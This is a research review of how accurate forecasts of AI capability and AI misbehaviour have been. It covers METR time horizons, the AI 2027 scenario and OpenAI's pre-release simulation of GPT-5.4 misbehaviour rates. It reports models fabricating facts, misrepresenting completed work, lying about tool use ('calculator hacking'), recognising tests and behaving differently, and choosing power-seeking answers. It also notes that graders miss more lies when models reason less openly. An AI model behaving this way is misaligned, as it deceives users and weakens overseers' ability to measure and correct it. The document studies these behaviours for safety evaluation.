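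For their backtest, they fitted a straight line to the leading systems' capability up to the start of September 2024 and extended it by a year. The forecast was slightly too low. They had deliberately chosen the least favourable date, just before developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every system that set a new record after the cutoff was a reasoning model. This made the test severe, but it is only one test. Repeating it with starting dates in calmer periods would show how the method usually performs.

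How large the miss looks also depends on the units. Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace in the full data and found one in April 2024, with capability rising by 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. A forecast that extended the earlier rate for a year from that point would have been 0.34 units too low, about a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Using Ho and colleagues' conversion to METR's scale, the same error is a 3.5x underestimate of the time horizon (this report's calculation). However, their method for detecting such a change also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none.

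The conversion had an R² of 0.85. To test it, Ho and colleagues fitted it to a random 60% or so of the systems and kept the rest for validation. This tested the conversion on held-out systems, but it was not a backtest, because the systems used for fitting could include some released after those being predicted.

### AI 2027 and the expert panels

Some forecasts rest more on judgement than on a fitted curve. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass humans. The group later found that, on the quantities it could measure, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A July 2026 note raised the figure to about 75%.

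A grade of this kind can be read as a slope below one:

$$\text{observed progress} \approx 0.65 \times \text{predicted progress}$$

The scenario predicted too much change, as did the forecaster in the example with five invented pairs. At 65% of the scenario's pace, a development it places 24 months after publication would arrive after 37 months. At 75%, it would arrive after 32 months (own arithmetic).

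The reading is exact only if predicted progress follows a straight line. If the scenario has progress growing with the square of time, 65% of the pace means only 42% of the predicted growth. The grade is also a self-assessment that averages over different quantities, and it has changed over time. If both grades count from April 2025, progress in the first half of 2026 must have run at about 90% of the scenario's pace (own arithmetic), so a reader who slowed the rest of the scenario to 65% would have overcorrected.

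Panels assembled by the Forecasting Research Institute made the opposite error and underestimated progress. In a 2022 tournament, the institute asked specialists and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on earlier questions) when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The specialists' median answer was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. On four AI questions including this one, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. In 2026 the institute reported that the median expert on its newer panel also seemed to be substantially underestimating progress.

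Recent forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research were also too low. METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the company's systems had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on a benchmark index that Anthropic uses. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz also puts the result several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which was therefore too slow on this measure, although it was too fast on the average of others.

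METR's estimate also has weaknesses. The published report lacks most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, because Anthropic removed it. The index covers tasks that are easy to check. METR also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

Averaging these errors would be a mistake, because a reader usually relies on one forecaster at a time. The scenario predicted faster progress than occurred and a panel predicted slower progress, so moving the dates later might improve the scenario's forecasts but would make the panel's worse. The forecasters also answered different questions. The panels gave probabilities for set milestones, while the scenario described a single path, which was likely to be too fast or too slow even if the forecasters had judged the odds correctly.

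### Changed tests and repeated sources

All these comparisons depend on measurements that shift over time. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public record on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. For seven systems, it regressed the log of the horizon on METR's new suite against the log of the horizon on the old one and found a slope of 1.21 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). Doubling the horizon on the old suite thus corresponds to multiplying it by about 2.3 on the new one.

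The change of suite accounts for much of an apparent acceleration. METR's doubling time for systems released since 2023 fell from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new. Dividing 165 by Costa's slope gives 137 (own arithmetic), so most of the fall would have occurred even without faster improvement. However, the 207-day forecast was 2.1x too low even on the old suite, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 56 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's was 289.

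Costa ran a similar check on six systems that had taken both MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.98 when he converted scores to logits, 1.31 with plain percentages and 1.98 with logarithms. So whether the new test widens the differences between systems depends on the scale, and a forecaster who joins the two tests has to choose a scale. Six or seven systems are too few to settle such questions. Costa estimates that detecting a slope 10% away from 1 would take roughly 23 to 31 systems measured on both versions.

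The evidence also comes from few sources. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record, 52 come from METR's time-horizon programme, which is as concentrated as if fewer than two equally productive sources had supplied all 71. Results from the same tasks share errors. If the errors of any two of the 52 correlate at 0.5, together they measure the average level only about as precisely as two independent measurements would (own arithmetic). Shared errors affect the estimated growth rate less, because an error that affects all systems equally cancels when systems are compared. Kwa and colleagues give this as their reason for trusting their slope more than any single horizon.

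Only seven of the 62 systems have both a time horizon and an estimate of the computing power used in training. Forecasters therefore cannot yet separate errors in a model from errors in its inputs, as Hausfather and colleagues did for climate projections. If a forecast of AI capability is wrong, the public record will rarely show whether developers used more computing power than expected or got more capability from it.

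Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested whether the four "economic" benchmarks on a public leaderboard, which imitate paid professional work, measure anything beyond general ability. He ran two tests, with thresholds fixed in advance. In the structural test, he removed the ability common to all the benchmarks, looked for groups that still rose and fell together, and found no separate economic group. In the predictive test, he predicted each benchmark from the other eleven, first with a single average score and then with three underlying factors. For the economic benchmarks, the single score gave an R² of 0.77 and the three factors gave 0.81.

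These results are compatible. The structural test detects a group only when the shared pattern is large, and 96 systems and settings with complete scores are a small sample for that, while the predictive test can detect a modest gain. The gain appeared with linear methods, which predicted best, but reversed with methods based on decision trees. Zhu hid only one economic benchmark at a time, so the other three could still help to predict it.

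One well-chosen index can therefore predict most of the variation in scores on the economic benchmarks, but part of that predictive power comes from release date. Release timing and scale alone gave an R² of 0.46, and the main factor behind the scores closely follows release date. This trend over time doesn't help a buyer choose between two systems released in the same month, so an R² of 0.77 calculated across older and newer systems overstates how well the index would predict the difference between them.

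## How accurate are forecasts of AI misbehaviour and risk?

Forecasts of misbehaviour are easier to check than forecasts of capability, because the outcomes arrive quickly and in large numbers. Within weeks of releasing a chatbot, a developer can count how often it lies or produces hateful text in hundreds of thousands of real conversations. OpenAI has done this for several versions of ChatGPT and compared the counts with forecasts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports the forecast and the outcome for each kind of misbehaviour, so readers can run the regression tests on them.

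### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method starts with a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model. The researchers cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. Another AI model, the grader, checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies showing each kind is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the new model is in use, the same grader counts the same kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations.

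Eleven of the 20 categories are disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. One of the nine records whether the model mentions in its written reasoning that someone is testing it.

Developers more often test new models on "challenging prompts", conversations picked because earlier models misbehaved in them. These tests help find weaknesses, but OpenAI warns in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 that error rates on them do not represent average use. Models can also often recognize conventional tests and may behave differently in them. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classed at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

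### Published results and amendments

Williams and colleagues made forecasts for the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which are reasoning models. They reconstructed the first two sets after the outcomes were available. For GPT-5.4, they publicly registered forecasts and a scoring method on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered, but the researchers scored the April forecasts, which they registered before seeing the outcomes but after the release.

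After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected two mistakes. One had weakened the challenging-prompts comparison. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. This made the naive baseline of assuming the same rate as the previous model look worse than it was. The table shows how the p-values for the hypothesis that the simulation beats each alternative changed.

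| Version of the analysis | Against the previous model's rate | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After both corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The final analysis therefore doesn't support the claim that simulation predicts better than the previous rate. There is some evidence that it predicts better than challenging prompts, though Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory. The challenging-prompts forecast was also easy to beat. To turn test scores into rates, the researchers fitted a separate line for each category to only three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4.

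Other results look better. Across 60 pairs of forecast and observed rates from the three releases, the correlation is 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5x, though the largest errors are roughly ten times that size.

The simulation was also good at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Among 13 cases of disallowed content in which the rate changed by at least 1.5x, it predicted the direction correctly in 12, compared with seven for predictions based on challenging prompts. Three of the six failures with challenging prompts were ties, because no model had produced any extremist content on those prompts. Across all categories, the simulation was right for 84% of changes of at least 1.5x.

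A developer can identify those 13 cases only after a release, but can see beforehand where the simulation forecasts a change of at least 1.5x. There were 12 such forecasts among the same categories, and 10 had the right direction (own arithmetic), which is still a useful record. These forecasts compare one simulated rate with another, so errors common to both simulations cancel.

### Testing the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4

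The table gives all 20 categories, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5x too low |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1x too high |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4x too high |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | under 1.1x |
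| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2x too low |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7x too low |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6x too low |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21x too low |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2x too low |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0x too low |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3x too high |
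| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | none |
| Violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 1.2x too low |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 | 1.6x too low |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 1.1x too high |
| Claiming background work | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | 1.5x too high |
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.7x too low |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5x too low |
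| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5x too high |
| Mentioning a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.2x too high |

The rates range from 2 to 322, so the four most common faults would dominate any regression on the raw rates. Taking base-10 logarithms makes a twofold error count the same in every row. The next table applies the usual tests to the logarithms, first for all 20 categories and then without calculator hacking. All calculations from these pairs, here and in the next two subsections, are this report's own.

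| Measure | Simulation, 20 | Previous rate, 20 | Simulation, 19 | Previous rate, 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Slope | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Intercept | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Observed rate divided by forecast (geometric mean) | 1.48 | 1.16 | 1.29 | 1.10 |
| p-value of the joint F-test | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| Root mean squared error | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

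With all 20 categories, the simulation fails the joint test (F = 4.5). Without the logarithms, the fitted line is

$$\text{observed rate} = 2.6 \times (\text{forecast rate})^{0.80}$$

A forecast of 1 per 100,000 therefore corresponds to an observed rate of about 2.6, and a forecast of 10 to about 17. A forecast of 100 is nearly right, corresponding to about 106. About a third of the squared error is systematic (20% from bias and 13% from the slope), and the rest is scatter.

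With the forecasts on the vertical axis, the slope is 0.95. An efficient forecast would have a slope of r² on those axes, which is 0.77 here, so a slope close to 1 does not mean that the scale is almost perfect.

The baseline, which assumes that GPT-5.4 misbehaves as often as GPT-5.2, does slightly better overall than the simulation. It passes the joint test and has a smaller root mean squared error, and its median error is the same, at 1.5x. Its forecasts also have a correlation of 0.87, because some faults are more than 100 times as common as others and mostly stay that way from one model to the next. The simulation's correlation of 0.88, or 0.91 over 60 pairs, is therefore weak evidence that it predicts how a new model will differ from the previous one.

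### The effect of calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web-browsing tool to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast that the rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7, but it rose to 35.2. This one category accounts for 61% of the simulation's squared error on the logarithmic scale.

Without it, the simulation passes the joint test at the 5% level and has a lower root mean squared error than the baseline (0.24 against 0.32). If any other single category is removed instead, the baseline still has the lower error. The conclusion about the method therefore depends on whether one of the 20 pairs belongs in the test.

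Excluding a failure after seeing it makes almost any method look better, and a developer wants forecasts mainly to catch surprises like calculator hacking. There is still a case for excluding it here. Williams and colleagues trace most of the error to a mismatch between the simulation and the real ChatGPT, which they say they have since fixed. If they have, the forecasts for the next model should resemble those for the other 19 pairs more than those for all 20. A new set of forecasts that includes calculator hacking would test the fix fairly.

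The forecasts still underestimate misbehaviour on average when calculator hacking is excluded, and for a safety forecast this is more dangerous than overestimating it. Observed rates are on average 1.29 times the forecasts, and a test of the average error alone rejects zero at the 5% level (t = 2.15), although the joint test does not reject.

The choice of score matters as well. The registered test did not use logarithmic errors. It scored each forecast rate $q$ by how improbable it made the actual count of $K$ incidents in $N$ replies:

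$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\Big(K\ln q + (N-K)\ln(1-q)\Big)$$

For rare events, the penalty for a given multiplicative error is proportional to how common the event is. The 2.5x error on fabricated facts therefore adds 1.4 times as much to the penalty as the 21x error on calculator hacking. The baseline still scores slightly better than the simulation when calculator hacking is excluded, but the simulation would score better if fabricated facts were excluded. The score suits a developer who cares about the total number of incidents. A large error about a rare but grave fault would barely affect it, since the 3.5x error on extremism adds only about a fortieth as much as the error on fabricated facts.

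The p-values in both tables also assume that the categories are independent, which they are not. One model wrote all the replies, one grader judged them, and a single reply can count as both a fabricated fact and a lie about tools. If the errors of every pair of categories correlated at only 0.1, the t value for bias over all 20 categories would fall from 2.2 to about 1.2, well short of significance.

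### Predicting changes from the previous model

Subtracting GPT-5.2's rate from both the forecast and the outcome, on the logarithmic scale, removes the lasting differences between categories and leaves the forecast change and the actual change. For all 20 categories, the correlation falls from 0.88 to 0.39 and the slope from 0.80 to 0.45. Without calculator hacking, the correlation between the changes is 0.73 and the slope is 0.96, so the other 19 forecasts contain a good deal of information about what changed. Chance error in GPT-5.2's measured rate slightly inflates both change correlations (0.39 and 0.73), because it affects the forecast change and the actual change in the same way.

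Williams and colleagues make a similar argument from the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5x. The simulation was closer than the baseline in eight of them. Selecting these categories favours the simulation, because a forecast of "no change" must be wrong by at least 1.5x in every one. In the nine categories that changed less, the simulation was closer in only three.

Selecting categories by the size of the forecast change avoids the problem. In eight categories, the simulation's forecast differed from the previous model's observed rate by at least 1.5x. The forecast was closer to the outcome than the previous rate was in four of these, and in the other four a developer would have done better to assume no change. For example, the simulation correctly forecast a threefold rise in lying about tools, but wrongly forecast that fabricated facts would halve.

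Combining the simulation with the previous model's real rate may work better than using either alone. Multiplying that real rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the previous model's cancels any error that scales both simulated rates equally. For the nine categories with published figures, all of them disallowed content, this gives a root mean squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.23 for the simulation alone and 0.29 for the previous rate alone. Nine categories are too few to show that the improvement is real.

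### Where the errors came from

Williams and colleagues split the error into two parts, much as Hausfather and colleagues did for climate projections. After the release, they ran a second simulation in which GPT-5.4 replied to its own users' conversations instead of GPT-5.2's. The total error is then a product:

$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{observed}} = \frac{\text{second simulation}}{\text{observed}} \times \frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{second simulation}}$$

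The first ratio compares the same model and users, so it measures how far the simulated ChatGPT differs from the real one. The second measures the effect of using conversations from before the release. Most of the largest errors came from the difference between the simulated and real ChatGPT. With a perfect imitation, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5x. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation and the real service used different software to generate replies.

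Chance can't explain the error in the calculator hacking forecast. If the simulation produced about 200,000 replies, one for each GPT-5.2 conversation in the sample, the forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 was based on about three replies with calculator hacking. The true rate would have produced about 70 (own arithmetic).

If one faulty component caused most of the error, repairing it is better than recalibrating every forecast with the fitted line, which would add error to categories the fault didn't affect. For example, the line would raise the forecast for mentioning a test from 2.7 to 5.8, although the observed rate was 2.2 (own arithmetic).

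Even a perfect simulation could still be wrong about future rates, because the rates themselves change over time. For the typical category, the observed rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Part of that weekly variation probably reflects changes OpenAI made to the model's instructions during the period. The researchers suggest using only the most recent conversations in future.

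The comparison can't detect errors by the grader, because the same grader produces both the forecasts and the outcomes. If it misses half of all lies, the forecast and the observed rate are both half the true figure, so they still agree. The grader reads the model's written reasoning to judge whether a falsehood was deliberate, so it would miss more lies if future models reasoned less openly. The sample also leaves out ChatGPT's business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

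The researchers also looked for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed, and found none in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. They conclude that no unlisted kind occurred more often than about 3 times per 100,000 replies. This conclusion assumes that their automated search finds any fault that appears at least ten times, but the evidence for that is thin. The search would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that is only one fault, which is fairly common and which the researchers already knew about.

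### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer models reply to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the rates for 19 categories with those in real use.

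Forecast and observed rates correlate at 0.65 when the forecasts use WildChat, compared with 0.91 when they use recent private conversations. In the three releases that Williams and colleagues studied, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

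Sheahan and Carroll describe the WildChat forecasts as close to proportional because the fitted line has a slope of 1.2. If that line predicts the logarithm of the real rate from the logarithm of the WildChat rate, the WildChat rates vary too little, with about 54% of the spread of the real ones. If it instead predicts the WildChat logarithm from the real one, the WildChat rates vary far too much, and the slope for correcting a forecast would be 0.35 (own arithmetic).

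The forecasts were worst for the six categories most connected with agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others, but that 95% of all forecasts were within a factor of 11. Since the six categories make up nearly a third of the total, most of their forecasts must also have been within that range, and a few very large errors probably account for the figure of 37. Old conversations consisting mostly of one or two short questions are still a poor guide to how a model behaves with tools.

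They also used WildChat to rank models from four companies. For the 11 models that appeared in both rankings, the order almost exactly matched the one from Petri, Anthropic's automated test for misaligned behaviour (rank correlation 0.97). But neither ranking was checked against how often the other companies' models misbehave in real use. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both tests may largely measure general quality.

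### Coding agents and later releases

A coding agent's behaviour depends on files, websites and other tools that change all the time, and letting an unreleased model act on the real ones could cause the harm being forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. To measure realism, they asked a third model to tell real from simulated work. At first, the third model mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitator the original transcript, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to online services, the error rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

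When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks in this setting, its rates of misbehaviour were close to those in real use. This tests how well the tools were imitated, but not the other source of error, which is that a new model may take on different tasks or attempt them differently. The researchers also forecast rates for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI says was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories before release.

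OpenAI used this kind of simulation again for GPT-5.5, estimating rates of disallowed content on conversations resembling real use. In September 2026, it reported a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misalignment as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a forecast of relative risk, and its accuracy will remain unknown until someone compares it with the flags the two models receive in real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions more generally that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

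### Faults too rare to observe in testing

Replaying conversations can't measure very rare faults. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. If a fault occurs at that rate, a simulation of 200,000 replies has a 37% chance of containing no examples. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but would occur about ten times in 100 million real conversations (own arithmetic).

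Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to extrapolate to such faults. A language model's replies are partly random, so a question that it refuses 999 times may get a harmful answer the next time. The researchers estimate this probability for each test question instead of recording a single pass or fail. They then look at how the highest probability rises as the number of questions grows. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that one question in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, suggests that for large $n$ it often follows a power law:

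$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

The researchers estimate $C$ and $k$ from the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend the line to larger $n$. Suppose one question in 100 has at least a 0.0001% chance of a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.01% chance. Each tenfold increase in $n$ then multiplies $-\ln Q$ by two-thirds. The forecast probability of a harmful answer is 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 questions, 1.7% for the worst of 100,000 and 6.5% for the worst of a million. These forecasts are sensitive to the few values used. If the one-in-1,000 figure were 0.005%, the forecast for a million questions would be 2.6% (own arithmetic).

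A developer may care more about the chance of at least one harmful answer than about the worst question. If question $i$ has probability $p_i$, that chance is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The chance that a model misbehaves at least once can be high even when every question looks safe. If each of 100,000 questions has a one in 100,000 chance of producing misbehaviour, the chance of at least one case is 63% (own arithmetic, assuming independence).

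Jones and colleagues tested the method on several of Anthropic's Claude models. They used 100 to 1,000 questions about making dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the results for up to 90,000 others. For comparison, they also fitted a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, to all the probabilities instead of only the highest ones.

| Forecast quantity | Average error, extrapolating from the highest probabilities | Average error, log-normal |
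|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst question | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of questions above a danger threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so 1.7 means a typical error of about 50x and 0.8 means about 6x. The new method is much more accurate than the log-normal curve but far less accurate than OpenAI's simulation, which forecasts common faults.

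Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* emphasizes that 86% of forecasts extrapolating from 900 questions to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts for the worst question were that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or about 3,000x (own arithmetic). Anyone relying on a single forecast would need a way to recognize the bad ones, and the paper lists uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make.

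The method's errors were usually overestimates, which are less dangerous here than underestimates. It underestimated the worst question's probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve. In a related experiment, it tended to overestimate slightly, and by more the further it extrapolated. However, a developer who saw too many false alarms might start to ignore them.

Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned choices, such as a model picking the multiple-choice answer that would give it more power. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice had an average error of 0.05, against 0.12 for the log-normal curve, which Anthropic describes as a 2.5-fold improvement. But that average includes questions for which the model had already preferred the misaligned answer during testing. The method is meant for questions where it had not, and on those the errors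 were 0.14 for the method and 0.18 for the log-normal curve.

All of these tests drew the questions for the forecast and the outcome from the same source, so they show how well the method extrapolates to more questions of the same kind. Real users may ask different things, and attackers adapt to what works. The tests also extrapolated to at most about 1,000 times as many questions. Going from 1,000 test questions to the billions that a popular model receives each day would mean extrapolating to at least a million times as many.

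## When is a forecast good enough to act on?

A forecast is good enough to act on when its likely errors would not change the decision, so the required accuracy depends on the decision being made.

A developer with time to fix only a few faults before a release needs to know which will be most common. OpenAI's simulation of GPT-5.4 was good enough for that. In the rates Williams and colleagues published, the seven kinds of misbehaviour with the highest forecasts were also the seven most common in real use. Doubling every forecast would not have changed the list. A developer can check a forecast for this purpose by counting how many of the top cases it identified, or by calculating a rank correlation.

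A developer deciding whether to replace one model with another may only need to know which faults will become more common and which less common. The relevant test is then the share of changes whose direction the forecast got right. A forecaster who predicted changes three times too large would still pass. This test is not enough if the size of the change matters, because it treats a rise from 1 to 2 per 100,000 the same as a rise from 1 to 200 per 100,000.

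A decision based on a fixed limit requires more of a forecast, because the level must be right near the limit. Errors far from the limit don't change the decision. If the limit is 10, a forecast of 300 leads to the same decision as the correct figure of 150.

### A release threshold of 10 per 100,000

Suppose a developer will delay a release if a particular fault would occur in more than 10 of every 100,000 replies. (The rule is invented.) The simulation forecasts a rate of 5, which looks safe. However, OpenAI's simulation underestimated most rates for GPT-5.4, especially low ones. The line fitted to its 20 forecasts gives

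$$\log_{10}(\text{corrected rate}) = 0.42 + 0.80\,\log_{10} 5 = 0.98$$

The corrected rate is therefore about 9.5, just under the limit. The observed rates scattered around the line with a standard deviation of 0.32 on the logarithmic scale. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of exceeding the limit is

$$P(\text{rate} > 10) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{1 - 0.98}{0.32}\right) \approx 47\%$$

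where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. Without calculator hacking, the category with the 21x error, the corrected rate is about 7 and the chance falls to 26%. All calculations from these 20 pairs, here and in the next subsection, are own arithmetic.

The assumption that the errors are normally distributed is doubtful, because calculator hacking is 2.9 standard deviations from the line and fewer than one in 250 normally distributed errors would be that large. The two percentages are also calculated as if the slope and intercept were known exactly. Allowing for uncertainty in the slope and intercept changes each percentage by at most about one point, but only if the 20 errors are independent and the next model's errors follow the same pattern.

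A cruder method, which uses neither the line nor the normal distribution, is to count how often the observed rate was more than twice the forecast. This happened in five of the 20 categories, which suggests a 25% chance that the observed rate will be above 10 when the forecast is 5. The three estimates differ widely, but all of them put the risk of the release well above what the raw forecast suggests.

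If the developer had applied the limit to each of GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the raw forecasts would have been on the correct side of 10 in 17. They would have missed calculator hacking and sexual content involving minors, and given a false alarm for claims of background work. The developer could instead have delayed whenever the corrected rate exceeded 10, which happens when the raw forecast is above 5.3. That rule would also have been right in 17 categories, with one miss and two false alarms. Using GPT-5.2's observed rates, without any simulation, would have been right in 17 as well.

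### When a miss costs more than a delay

Whether to accept an extra false alarm to avoid a miss depends on what each would cost. Let $k$ be the cost of releasing a model that exceeds the limit, divided by the cost of a needless delay. Delaying has the lower expected cost when the probability $p$ of exceeding the limit satisfies

$$p > \frac{1}{1+k}$$

This is the same reasoning that gives net benefit its weights. The table shows the forecasts above which the developer should delay.

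| Cost of a miss relative to a delay | Delay if the chance exceeds | Forecast that triggers a delay, all 20 categories | Without calculator hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| 2 times | 33% | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| 3 times | 25% | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| 9 times | 10% | 1.6 | 3.5 |

With a forecast of 5, the developer should release the model under either fit if a miss and a delay are equally bad. If a miss is three times as bad, the developer should delay under either fit. Whether the fit includes calculator hacking affects the decision only if a miss is between about 1.1 and 2.9 times as bad as a delay.

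The calculation treats every miss as equally harmful, although a rate of 200 per 100,000 would do more harm than a rate of 11. It also leaves out a third option, releasing the model to a small group first. In 300,000 replies, a fault would occur about 15 times at a rate of 5 per 100,000 and about 30 times at a rate of 10, and that difference is usually enough to tell the two rates apart. American bank regulators suggest similar caution when a bank must use a model before validation is complete. But a limited release is unsuitable if a single failure would be a disaster.

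### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

Many forecasts about advanced AI can't be recalibrated because there are no past outcomes to compare them with. In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal criticized the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, which forecasts when an AI system will be able to do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. Titotal argued that people should not base life decisions on a model unless it has strong conceptual justification or has been checked against existing data, and that this model met neither condition.

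One objection concerned the shape of the curve. In one version of the model, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the total time for that doubling and all later ones is

$$4.5\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \frac{4.5}{0.1} = 45 \text{ months}$$

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whether it starts at an hour or a nanosecond. titotal also showed that curves that gave very different forecasts fitted the past data about equally well.

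*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* agrees that many curves fit the data but defends faster-than-exponential growth. It argues that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, so the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential to become infinite. This argument supports acceleration at some stage, but not the 10% figure or the date when it starts.

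The modellers also admitted they had not checked how well the model reproduced past time horizons before publishing it. After they fixed a programming error, the accelerating curve fitted the past better and the exponential one worse. So some of the validation titotal wanted had been possible from the start. Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, with a few smaller changes, moved the median arrival date under one forecaster's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

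The modellers' main defence was that everyone has to rely on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school could estimate a 10% chance that AI transforms the economy before they graduate, and decide that the degree is still worthwhile. If they ignored the possibility because it is speculative, they would in effect be assuming that it is far away. The modellers think combining an imperfect model with intuition is better than using intuition alone. titotal recommended plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty. The modellers agreed but said people still need rough probabilities to know which possibilities to prepare for.

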